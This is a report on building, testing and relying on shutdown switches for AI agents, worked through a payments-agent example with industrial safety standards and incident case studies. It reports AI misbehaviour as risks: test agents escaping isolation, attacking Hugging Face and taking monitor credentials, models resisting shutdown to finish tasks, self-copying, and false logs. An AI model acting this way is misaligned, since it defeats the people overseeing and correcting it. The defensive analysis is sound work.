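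A replacement that its developer considers an improvement can also disappoint users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, leaving users no older model to return to. Many complained, some because they had built their routines around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmer manner. Sam Altman said that the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 had also been broken for part of the first day, which made the new model seem less intelligent than it was.

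Altman promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and it returned within days. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work was a mistake. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API never lost access. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. A planned retirement is a loss of service with a known date, so a deployer can use the same fallback for it as for an unplanned loss.

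Under the June 2026 draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, banks and other lenders should plan for a model becoming unavailable, getting worse or failing. Possible fallbacks include manual work, a substitute model or a backup arrangement. Contracts for outside models should cover continuity and exit. For important outside AI models, institutions should also consider the risks of depending on a few providers and of updates that change how a model behaves. Human oversight should include ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, such as kill switches.

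The draft sets no maximum outage and lets each institution choose its own fallback. This is reasonable for guidance that covers both large banks and small rural cooperatives, but it would allow a bank to name a fallback that could handle only a fraction of its work. RBI also wants customers dealing with an AI system to be able to ask for a human instead. This may help more than the continuity rules, because a bank that offers it has to employ people who can do the work, and those people get regular practice.

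EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the central bank issued the guidance on 3 December. The guidance still calls for people to be able to suspend or deactivate AI systems, though RBI may have changed other wording since June. Further requirements for AI may follow.

For some work, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to plan for its failure.

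### Keeping evidence and telling people

People in a hurry to restore a service often destroy the evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI lost its agents' message board this way in July. Before anyone repairs or reinstalls the payments agent, the group should copy its logs, instructions, settings, stored memory and queue to a place the agent cannot write to. Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording what the responders do and limiting who can read these records, because they may contain private data or details of unrepaired weaknesses.

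Investigators should look beyond the system where they first saw the problem. Otherwise, according to Nelson and colleagues, the incident may continue unnoticed elsewhere. If one copy of the payments agent has changed suppliers' bank details, staff need to check every other copy and anything else that uses the same credentials.

The organisation also has to tell the people affected. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to sort customers into groups in advance and contact the safety-critical ones first, such as companies that run mental health or cybersecurity applications. A public announcement and an email may be enough for individual subscribers.

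The group could rank its suppliers by how much an early warning would help them. A supplier whose bank details have leaked can watch for fraud if it hears within the hour, while one that was overpaid can wait until the next day. A useful notice covers what happened, what the recipient should do and when to expect more news. It should leave out guesses about the cause, which are often wrong, and never ask for bank details, because criminals who hear about the incident may send fake notices that do.

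### What to require before a restart

Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass was, so during the suspension they had to settle what would count as a sufficient repair. Anthropic is now drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easy it is to find. A deployer can avoid a similar argument by writing down its restart conditions before anything goes wrong.

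The most important condition for restarting the agent is that investigators can reproduce the cause of the fault. If they can make a test copy of the agent repeat the fault, and the repaired version does not under the same conditions, they have good evidence that the repair works. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root cause before a restored system goes back into use, and checking backups for damage before relying on them.

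If nobody can find the cause, the group could restart the agent only under a restriction that would prevent the harm whatever the cause was. An agent that has corrupted billing records, for example, could go back to paying invoices without permission to edit those records. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They want extensive testing, ideally by outsiders, and would retire the model if no reliable repair exists.

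The group can calculate how much testing a repair needs. Suppose the fault affected one invoice in 1,000. If the repair had achieved nothing, the chance of seeing no errors in n test invoices would be:

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% at about 3,000 invoices, so 3,000 without an error are fairly strong evidence that the repair has helped. For a fault that affected one invoice in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000, which is 11 days' work for the agent. The group could rerun old invoices through a test copy much faster. But old invoices may not include whatever set off the fault, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

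A high success rate may not be enough if someone is trying to defeat the repair. If Fable 5's new classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt was independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic answers that when an attempt gets through, the model's response may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The decision therefore depends as much on the harm from the remaining failures as on how often they happen.

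### A one-page plan for the payments agent

The group's plan has to be short enough for a tired clerk to follow. The group should also keep a paper copy in case the network is down.

**First 5 minutes: whoever notices the problem**

1. Pause the agent. If it does not stop within a minute, call the bank and have it suspend the agent's credentials.
2. Ask the bank to hold any of the agent's payments that have not gone out.
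3. Phone the duty officer and describe what you saw. You do not need to know the cause.
4. Do not restart, reinstall or delete anything.

**First hour: the duty officer**

1. Check the bank's own records to confirm that payments have stopped.
2. Decide which effects are present: wrong payments, unauthorised actions, lost service or leaked data. If in doubt, assume unauthorised actions and cancel all the agent's credentials.
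3. Copy the logs, instructions, settings, memory and queue to storage the agent cannot reach.
4. Check other copies of the agent and every system it can change.
5. Start the simple payment program, unless the order records may be wrong. Give clerks the urgent invoices.
6. Warn anyone who can still prevent a loss, including suppliers whose bank details have leaked or changed.

**First day: the duty officer, finance and legal staff**

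1. List every wrong payment and changed record, and start recovering the money.
2. Send each affected supplier a notice with a phone number and the time of the next update.
3. Find out whether the group must tell regulators, insurers or the police, and by when.
4. Tell the model's developer what happened, in case other customers have the same problem.
5. Estimate the backlog for the next week and bring in more clerks if necessary.
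6. Choose one person to find the cause and another to approve the restart.

**Evidence required before a restart**

- Investigators can reproduce the fault and the repair prevents it, or a new restriction makes the same harm impossible.
- The group's record of payments matches the bank's.
- The alarm goes off when staff replay the incident on a test copy. If it missed the real fault, they have changed it.
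- The repaired agent has passed a test large enough for the fault's frequency.
- The person approving the restart has read the earlier warnings and does not answer for the payment deadline.
- The agent will restart on 1% of new invoices, with a written limit at which staff will stop it again.

If the alarm proves false, the duty officer can restart the agent without the last section. The 1% limit also keeps the agent away from the backlog at first. If it processed thousands of old invoices at once, including some that clerks had already paid by hand, it could create more duplicates.

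### Drills

A drill tests whether people and systems can do what the plan requires. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely failures, very harmful ones and behaviour that nobody has identified yet. To practise for unidentified behaviour, an organiser can tell the team about an effect but not its cause. For example, the team might learn only that three suppliers have complained about missing money, and then have to decide what to stop and whom to call.

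The group should also switch the real agent off occasionally, first on a quiet morning and later on a busy one. Staff can time how long it takes to stop payments, make the first manual payment and restore a copy of the billing records. They may discover that two clerks have lost permission to use the bank's website, and it is much better to learn this in a drill than during a month-end failure.

Clerks will slowly forget how to do work that the agent always does for them. The group could have them pay 5% of invoices by hand all year. That would be 137 invoices a day, a little more than two clerks' work, and it would also let the group regularly compare the clerks' decisions with the agent's.

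## How shutdown mechanisms fail

Staff who practise stopping the payments agent may press the button and find that the agent keeps paying. Engineers call this failure on demand, meaning that the shutdown mechanism does not work when someone uses it. Emergency shutdown systems at chemical plants and refineries have the same problem, and engineers there treat them as equipment with its own failure rate and test them accordingly.

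### What the industrial standards cover

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which divides a safety system into three parts. A sensor detects a dangerous condition, a "logic solver" selects the response, and a final element, such as a valve, carries it out.

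The payments agent's off switch has the same parts. The sensor is the alarm for duplicate payments, the logic solver is the software or manager that decides to stop the agent, and the final element is the bank's cancellation of the agent's credential. If any one of them fails, the payments continue.

A shutdown mechanism can fail in two ways. In a dangerous failure, it loses the ability to act, perhaps because the bank has changed its system and no longer recognises the group's cancellation command. In a safe failure, it stops a process that was working properly, a kind of false stop that engineers call a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand list the rate of spurious trips as a separate measure in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, since a mechanism can have few failures of one kind and many of the other.

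IEC 61511 grades safety functions by their chance of failure on demand. The lowest grade covers chances of at least 1% but less than 10%, and the range for each higher grade is ten times lower. The group assumed earlier that its stop would fail one time in ten, a rate just too high for the lowest grade.

Under the standard, engineers also may not assume that a plant's ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more unless they have built that system to the standard. The group should be at least as cautious about trusting the agent to obey when someone types "stop" into its instructions.

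### Hidden failures and test intervals

A broken off switch causes no trouble until somebody needs it, so the group could have one for months without knowing. A proof test looks for such hidden failures, usually by operating the mechanism on purpose. Between tests, the average chance of failure on demand is roughly:

**Chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2**

The failure rate counts only hidden, dangerous failures. The formula divides by two because a failure is about equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose the group's mechanism develops 0.2 hidden failures a year, or one every five years:

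- **Yearly tests:** 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10%
- **Monthly tests:** 0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2 = 0.83%

Yearly tests therefore give the one-in-ten chance of failure used in the earlier example. Monthly tests would raise the expected result of full deployment from $3.59 million to $3.98 million a year, before costs.

How often to test depends on what a test costs. A test that disrupts payments as much as a false stop costs $50,000, while one that only requires staff to pause the agent for a few minutes on a quiet morning might cost $1,000. The table leaves out the stop's other costs, which are the same in every row.

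| Tests a year | Chance of failure on demand | Expected result before costs | With tests at $50,000 each | With tests at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $3.59m | $3.54m | $3.59m |
| 4 | 2.5% | $3.91m | $3.71m | $3.91m |
| 12 | 0.83% | $3.98m | $3.38m | $3.97m |
| 52 | 0.19% | $4.01m | $1.41m | $3.96m |

The first few extra tests provide most of the gain. The group should test about once a quarter if tests are expensive and about once a month if they are cheap. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, requires companies to set their test frequency by calculating the chance of failure in this or a similar way.

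### What the formula assumes

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the formula and its conditions. Repairs must be quick compared with the test interval, and the formula's result must be small. Real emergencies must be rare, no more than one a year, and much less frequent than the tests. Otherwise an emergency will often reveal the fault before a test does.

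In *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) calculate how much more testing a safety system needs when a plant relies on it more often. In their example, a valve that has to relieve gas pressure twice a year needs about four tests a year, while one that has to do so 20 times a year needs about 36. If the limit on accidents is ten times as strict, 20 uses a year would require 359 tests, which would be impractical and would wear out the equipment. They suggest giving some credit for each time the system works in real use. The supermarket group can do the same with its six false stops a year, since each one shows that the parts it used still work.

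The formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this "overly optimistic" for many applications, because upsetting a live process to test its protection is often impractical or even dangerous. HSE gives the example of a valve that engineers can test fully only once every four years, when the plant shuts down. With that test alone, the valve's chance of failure on demand is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects a little over half the possible failures, lowers this to 1.5%. Hourly partial tests would lower it only to 1.4%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from failures that the partial test cannot detect.

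The group would have this problem if it practised on a test copy of the agent that was not connected to the bank. Suppose half the hidden failures are in the bank's part of the mechanism, and the group tests that part once a year and everything else monthly. The chance of failure is then 5.4%, far above the 0.83% that the group might report.

The formula's assumption of a steady failure rate is the one that fits AI systems worst. Valves corrode and stick at rates that engineers can measure across thousands of similar valves. IEC 61511 distinguishes these random failures from systematic ones, such as design errors, which it says cannot be given a statistical rate because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that software fails when a particular use exposes a design error, and that the chance of this does not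 grow with the time since the last test. Repeating the same test every month will not find an error that the test doesn't exercise.

The off switch for an AI agent consists largely of software, accounts and people, so its hidden failures usually come from changes to these. For example, someone might give the agent a second credential, start another copy of it, or remove a clerk's access to the bank. The group should therefore test the switch after each significant change as well as on fixed dates, and vary what the agent is doing when staff stop it.

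The rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year is hard to check. If it were the true rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 15 years, and no company will run the same agent with the same switch for that long.

### Two switches with the same weakness

Adding a second mechanism can help more than testing frequently, but the benefit depends on how the group combines the two mechanisms. Suppose the group has several alarms, each with 0.2 hidden failures a year and a yearly test. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives approximations for each arrangement, where F is the failure rate times the test interval, here 0.2.

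| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Unneeded trips |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | F ÷ 2 = 10% | As before |
| Two alarms, either of which stops the agent | F² ÷ 3 = 1.3% | About twice as many |
| Two alarms, both of which must agree | F = 20% | Far fewer |
| Three alarms, any two of which stop the agent | F² = 4% | Far fewer |

A manager who is tired of false stops might ask for a second alarm to confirm the first, but this would double the chance of missing a real fault. The three-alarm arrangement is more expensive than a single alarm, but it causes fewer false stops and misses fewer real faults.

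These figures hold only if the alarms fail independently. In a common cause failure, one event disables several mechanisms at once. If a tenth of the failures affect both alarms, the chance that neither works rises from 1.3% to 2.1%. Shared causes matter even more for reliable equipment, because two reliable devices rarely fail at the same time for separate reasons. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three sensors, a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, but those failures account for about 87% of the chance of failure on demand.

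Much of IEC 61511 therefore concerns independence. Designers must consider whether one cause could defeat several protections, such as a substance that blocks both a relief valve and a sensor. They should normally provide a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works independently of the logic solver. Once the safety system stops a process, the process should normally stay stopped until someone resets it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns against sharing a device between the control and safety systems, because that device's failure could both cause an emergency and disable the response.

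With AI agents, several failures can easily share one cause. If the alarm reads a log that the agent writes, a faulty agent can feed it false information. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, one malicious invoice may cause both to fail. Staff may need the same company login to pause the agent and to look up the bank's emergency number. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the cybersecurity tool that had detected them.

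The group can also turn some dangerous failures into safe ones. Suppose the agent cannot pay anyone without a permission that a separate program must renew every five minutes. If that program breaks, the payments stop and someone notices. If this makes three-quarters of the hidden failures visible, the chance of failure on demand with yearly tests falls from 10% to 2.5%. The group would have another 0.15 unneeded shutdowns a year, which at $50,000 each would cost $7,500 a year.

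### Knight Capital loses $460 million

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in an automated order system. The system was ordinary software, but like AI agents it could act through live accounts much faster than people could follow. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

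Knight had installed new code on its order router, which ran on eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and they never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

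When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of that trading. The trades also moved share prices, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

The first warnings had arrived from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its monitoring tool did not show the limits, raised no automatic alarms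 and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the earlier code, which had been safe only when orders did not carry the reused setting. Orders still arrived with that setting, and it now switched on the old function on those servers as well.

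Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC order contains no evidence that disconnecting the router would have failed, so a proof test of the disconnection alone might well have passed. The failures were in noticing the fault and deciding to stop. A limit that automatically cut off the router would have addressed both.

People do not always follow written rules about when to stop. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, reports that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have the means to do it.

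Drills can also cause losses, as Knight found in October 2011. The company used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to quote prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders. After its much larger failure in 2012, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

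### Cloudflare's switch causes an outage

A stop can also work as its designers intended and still cause an incident. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually introducing a change that let its firewall examine larger requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in some popular web software (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch built for disabling faulty firewall rules.

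Engineers had used this switch successfully before, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, and later code crashed when it tried to read the rule's missing results. This error had been in the code for many years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error messages.

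The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The change and its reversal each spread in about a minute, so Cloudflare spent nearly all of the 25 minutes working out what to do.

Cloudflare had released the firewall change gradually, but the kill switch used a system that updates every server within seconds. Emergency stops need that speed, but it was unnecessary for turning off an idle testing tool. A gradual release would probably have exposed the error while it affected few customers. A company could give its kill switch a gradual setting for routine use and an immediate one for emergencies.

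Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, after another change that spread across its whole network at once, and had not finished the safeguards it promised then. Cloudflare (2025) published a wider plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", on 19 December. The company had already said it would release settings gradually and with health checks, as it does with software. It also wants many of its systems to respond to a corrupt settings file by returning to a known good state or letting traffic through unchecked, instead of blocking it. This suits a website whose visitors mostly mean no harm, but a payments agent should stop all payments until someone has fixed the settings.

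*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still strongly supports killswitches, arguing that every system eventually does something unexpected and that people cope better when they have more ways to change its behaviour while it runs. Cloudflare's switch had helped in earlier incidents, so a better response to one bad outage than removing the switch is to test it on every kind of thing it might have to stop. The supermarket group should try stopping its agent halfway through a batch, at the end of the month, and while another program is waiting for its answer.

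### What makes AI systems harder to stop

A shutdown switch stops only the copies of a model that its owner can reach. Open weights are beyond anyone's reach once people have downloaded them, and even OpenAI found another copy of a model in use six days after shutting down the work it knew about. If an escaped agent is running on machines that belong to five companies, all five may have to act. If each independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all five will is 59%.

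Governments face a larger version of this problem. Colgan and colleagues find that current American proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and pay too little attention to how to carry out the decision. For example, someone would first have to find the machines, some of which may be abroad. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, and *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that the danger would come from systems "created in the US".

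Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop work it has already delegated or scheduled. The payments agent might ask a second agent to update supplier records, then schedule a batch of payments for midnight. Pausing the payments agent leaves both tasks in place. One remedy is to give helper agents only credentials that expire when the calling agent's do. Staff also need a list of scheduled tasks, and the drill should include cancelling them.

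Some agents act faster than anyone can respond. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and *The Law of Stop* includes a scenario in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio before its owner can react. Other failures are too gradual for anyone to notice. The same study describes an agent that drifts off course through many small steps, none of which would justify a stop. The group could catch this by comparing the agent's work each month with a fixed sample from its first month, instead of with the previous month's work.

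Some models have also resisted or ignored shutdown in tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a method for inserting stop requests into an agent's task, lists prioritising the task as one of the reasons the models gave. *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as the group does with its switch at the bank.

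Finally, other services may depend on the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. IEC 61511 covers a harder case, in which a process is safe only while something keeps controlling it. If an AI system manages the cooling of a hospital's medicine store, turning it off could ruin the medicines. The shutdown mechanism has to hand control to something simpler, such as a thermostat, and that handover can also fail when it is needed. The group should treat the handover as part of the mechanism and test the two together.

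### The case against relying on kill switches

Sceptics think President Trump is overconfident in saying of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reports. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Gates is more immediately concerned about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. In those cases the model may be doing what its user asks, so the developer might see no malfunction that would prompt a shutdown. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) argues that kill switches are no longer viable but containment still is.

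Knight Capital's staff could see the losses building up and still took 45 minutes to stop them. OpenAI's staff took weeks to stop their agents. In both cases, a better shutdown mechanism would have made little difference, because people did not decide to use it in time. If an agent has already copied itself elsewhere, there may be no way to shut it down.

A shutdown switch can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the payments example, a reliable switch makes it worthwhile to let the agent edit the billing system. If the switch fails more than about half the time, the group would have done better on average to keep the narrower deployment. A group that had never tested its switch would not know whether the failure rate was above that threshold.

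The usual reply is that a kill switch is one layer of protection among several. Under the safety standard IEC 61511, designers of chemical plants first try to make the process itself safe, then add alarms, automatic shutdowns, equipment that limits damage, and evacuation plans for any danger that remains. For an AI agent, the layers before the kill switch include isolation from other systems and limited permissions, such as denying the payments agent access to billing records.

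Anyone who makes this reply concedes much of what the sceptics say, and can also share Smith's preference for containment. The remaining disagreement is about whether the switch adds enough protection to justify its cost. Suppose limited permissions prevent nine out of ten harmful actions and the switch stops nine out of ten of the rest. If the two fail independently, one harmful action in 100 gets through. If whatever defeats the permissions also disables the switch half the time, about one in 20 gets through, which is about half as many as with permissions alone.

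Containment can also fail. OpenAI had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but someone still had to stop them after they escaped. Hugging Face could cut off those that were still active because its controls did not depend on OpenAI noticing a problem.

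## Which safeguards high risk tolerance does not remove

An organisation that is comfortable with risk may wonder whether it needs a kill switch at all, given how often people fail to use one in time. It has already decided to put up with some failures, and the switch, the drills and the person on call all cost money. But there is a fairly simple argument that it should have them anyway:

1. An organisation may accept risks to itself and to people who agree to share them.
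2. A deployed AI system can also harm people who have not agreed.
3. Testing will not find every failure before deployment.
4. Being able to stop the system reduces that harm at a modest cost.
5. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk should take precautions that cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

If all this is true, a risk-tolerant organisation can accept more failure, but it still has a duty to be able to stop the system.

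The last premise makes a sensible precaution a duty. American courts have applied something like it since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand ruled in a case about an unattended barge that had broken loose. He reasoned that an owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. For a payments agent with access to the billing system, the stop costs the supermarket group $0.7 million a year, including false stops, and cuts the average yearly loss from $4.8 million to $0.9 million. On those figures, the suppliers would have a strong case against the group if it went without the stop.

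### Risks nobody agreed to

Society routinely lets people impose risks on strangers. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. The group is therefore not necessarily doing anything wrong just because the suppliers have not consented.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits them. Driving roughly fits, since most pedestrians also travel by road or buy things that arrive by lorry. The suppliers benefit much less from the payments agent, which mostly saves the group money. Society also attaches conditions to driving, such as a licence, insurance and working brakes, and these apply even to drivers who don't mind crashing. American launch rules likewise let a company risk losing its own rockets but don't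 let it relax the limits that protect the public.

Consent is also harder to obtain than it looks. A supplier that depends on the group for half its sales will probably sign a contract that mentions the agent, even if it objects. Its signature is weak evidence of consent unless it knew what the agent could do and could afford to refuse.

### Systems that affect nobody else

Some AI systems can't hurt outsiders. For example, a hobbyist who runs a model on a disconnected computer to write jokes has no duty, under the argument above, to add safeguards beyond the power button.

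Few business systems are like this, and it is easy to overestimate how isolated a system is. OpenAI had isolated the test agents that broke into Hugging Face. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement, which calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. A company that wants to skip the other safeguards because its system is isolated should first pay someone to try to break out of it, and repeat the test whenever anyone adds a tool or a connection.

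### Systems with a good enough record

Testing is less likely to miss failures in simple systems. If a program can receive only 500 different inputs and always gives the same answer to each, its developers can test them all. For more complicated systems, a long safe record might substitute for exhaustive testing. American regulators can accept a good enough safety record in place of a rocket's flight safety system.

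The record would have to be very long. Suppose the group wanted to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a severe fault was below 1%. It would need n years without such a fault, where:

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ = 5%

This gives about 300 years of experience. A vendor with 300 customers could collect that much in one year, but only if the customers used the agent in similar ways, their faults were independent, and nobody changed the agent during the year. Developers update their models too often for many AI systems to qualify for an exemption like this.

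### Harm that is too fast to stop

Some harms, like the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database, are complete before anyone can react, so stopping the AI may not reduce the damage.

Stopping an agent may still prevent it from repeating a harm. An agent that has emailed one patient's record to a stranger may be about to email 400 more. But if a single action can do all the damage, the organisation has to prevent that action by withholding the permission, requiring a person to confirm it, or delaying it long enough for someone to cancel it. The organisation therefore has a stricter duty when nobody can stop a harm once it begins, and needs a better reason for letting the system cause it.

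### Whether a switch makes people reckless

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, enough to cancel its benefits. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect, but having a kill switch could similarly lead people to take more risks with an AI system.

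The payments agent shows how a switch could leave outsiders no safer. The table uses the earlier figures for severe faults, which have a 2% chance of occurring each year.

| Arrangement | Average yearly loss from severe faults | Loss if the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot edit billing records, no stop | $0.80m | $40m |
| Agent cannot edit billing records, stop works 90% of the time | $0.15m | $40m |
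| Agent can edit billing records, stop works 90% of the time | $0.76m | $200m |
| Agent can edit billing records, stop works 50% of the time | $2.20m | $200m |

If the group installs the stop and changes nothing else, severe faults cost about a fifth as much on average. If it then lets the agent edit billing records, nearly all of that saving is lost, and the worst loss is five times as large. If the stop also works only half the time, the average loss is almost three times what it was with no stop, which leaves the suppliers worse off than if the stop had never been installed.

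Some developers are widening access in this way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and its developers were more productive. Anthropic credits better safeguards and training with making failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities. The benefits may well justify the wider access. But if failures become a tenth as likely and ten times as harmful, the average loss stays the same while the worst case gets worse.

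Supporters of kill switches see the same effect as an advantage. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can shut down their agents to release them sooner and in higher-stakes markets. He is probably right, and this is fine when the developer bears the extra risk. But in the payments example, the group would earn about $1.2 million more a year by widening the agent's access, while the suppliers would bear most of the extra risk.

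The group can avoid this trap by choosing the agent's permissions as if the stop did not exist and then adding the stop, though this may reduce its profit. Before widening the agent's access, the group should have a record of successful drills and enough money or insurance to pay for the damage if the stop fails.

### Attacks on the switch

A shutdown switch is also a security risk, because an attacker who gains access to it can turn the system off at any time, perhaps to demand a ransom or to hide another crime.

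For the payments agent, a malicious stop would cost about as much as a false one, $50,000. Even one malicious stop a month would cost $600,000 a year, far less than the $3.2 million a year that the stop adds to the value of full deployment. The group can limit the damage further by making sure that a clerk's permission to stop the agent does not let anyone restart it or make payments.

A shutdown switch that covers a whole hospital or all of a developer's customers is a more attractive target than a narrower one, and an attacker could do much more harm with it. The owner might require two people to approve such a broad stop but let one person stop a single ward's system or a single customer's agent. The second approval makes a broad stop slower, which is another reason to have narrow ones.

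### Nine safeguards and how to test them

A system that can seriously harm outsiders still needs safeguards, though these objections show that a shutdown switch alone is not enough. The table lists the minimum safeguards for such a deployment, each with a pass-or-fail test.

| Safeguard | Reason | The organisation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Somebody has to keep the other eight working | Any employee can find the owner's name in five minutes, and the owner agrees that it is their job |
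| Limited permissions and spending | Limits work even when nobody has noticed a fault | It could repair or pay for the worst damage the system could do before the next working day |
| A stop the system cannot alter | A faulty system may ignore or disable controls within its reach | Staff can stop it halfway through a task, from an account it cannot use |
| Logs | People cannot stop or undo what they cannot see | An outsider can list everything the system did on a random day, and the list matches other companies' records |
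| Tested rollback | Stopping the system leaves the damage in place | Staff have restored an earlier version and a copy of the data within the target time |
| Fallback | People hesitate to stop a system if nothing else can do its work | Urgent work continued throughout the last drill |
| Someone on duty with authority | A switch is useless while everyone waits for permission | A phone call at a random hour reaches a person who can stop the system without asking anyone |
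| Drills | The other safeguards can break without anyone noticing | Staff have held a drill since the last major change and fixed what went wrong |
| Restart rules | People under pressure bring faulty systems back too soon | The conditions are in writing, and whoever approves a restart does not answer for the deadline |

Limited permissions protect the most, because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. They can also reduce the need for constant human review. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that helps run cloud services. Human review of its actions made it safer but limited what it could do alone, while permanent credentials let it work alone but raised the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it. For the same reason, the group keeps its stop switch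 at the bank.

Logs are probably the weakest item on the list at present. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly locked down their systems after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. A faulty agent can write false logs, so the test in the table compares the logs with other companies' records, such as the bank's.

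An organisation that fails one of these tests can still deploy the system, but it should know which safeguard it lacks and reduce the system's permissions to compensate. For example, if nobody is on duty at night, the organisation can have the bank refuse the agent's payments between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m.

### What can vary with risk tolerance

An organisation's attitude to risk should affect the settings of these safeguards. Two groups with the same payments agent might reasonably choose different numbers:

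| Setting | Cautious group | Risk-tolerant group |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a new version | 1% of invoices | 20% of invoices |
| Suspected duplicate payments before a pause | 20 an hour | 200 an hour |
| Time allowed to check an alarm about duplicates | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Payments that staff check afterwards | 5% | 0.5% |
| Full drills | Monthly | Quarterly |

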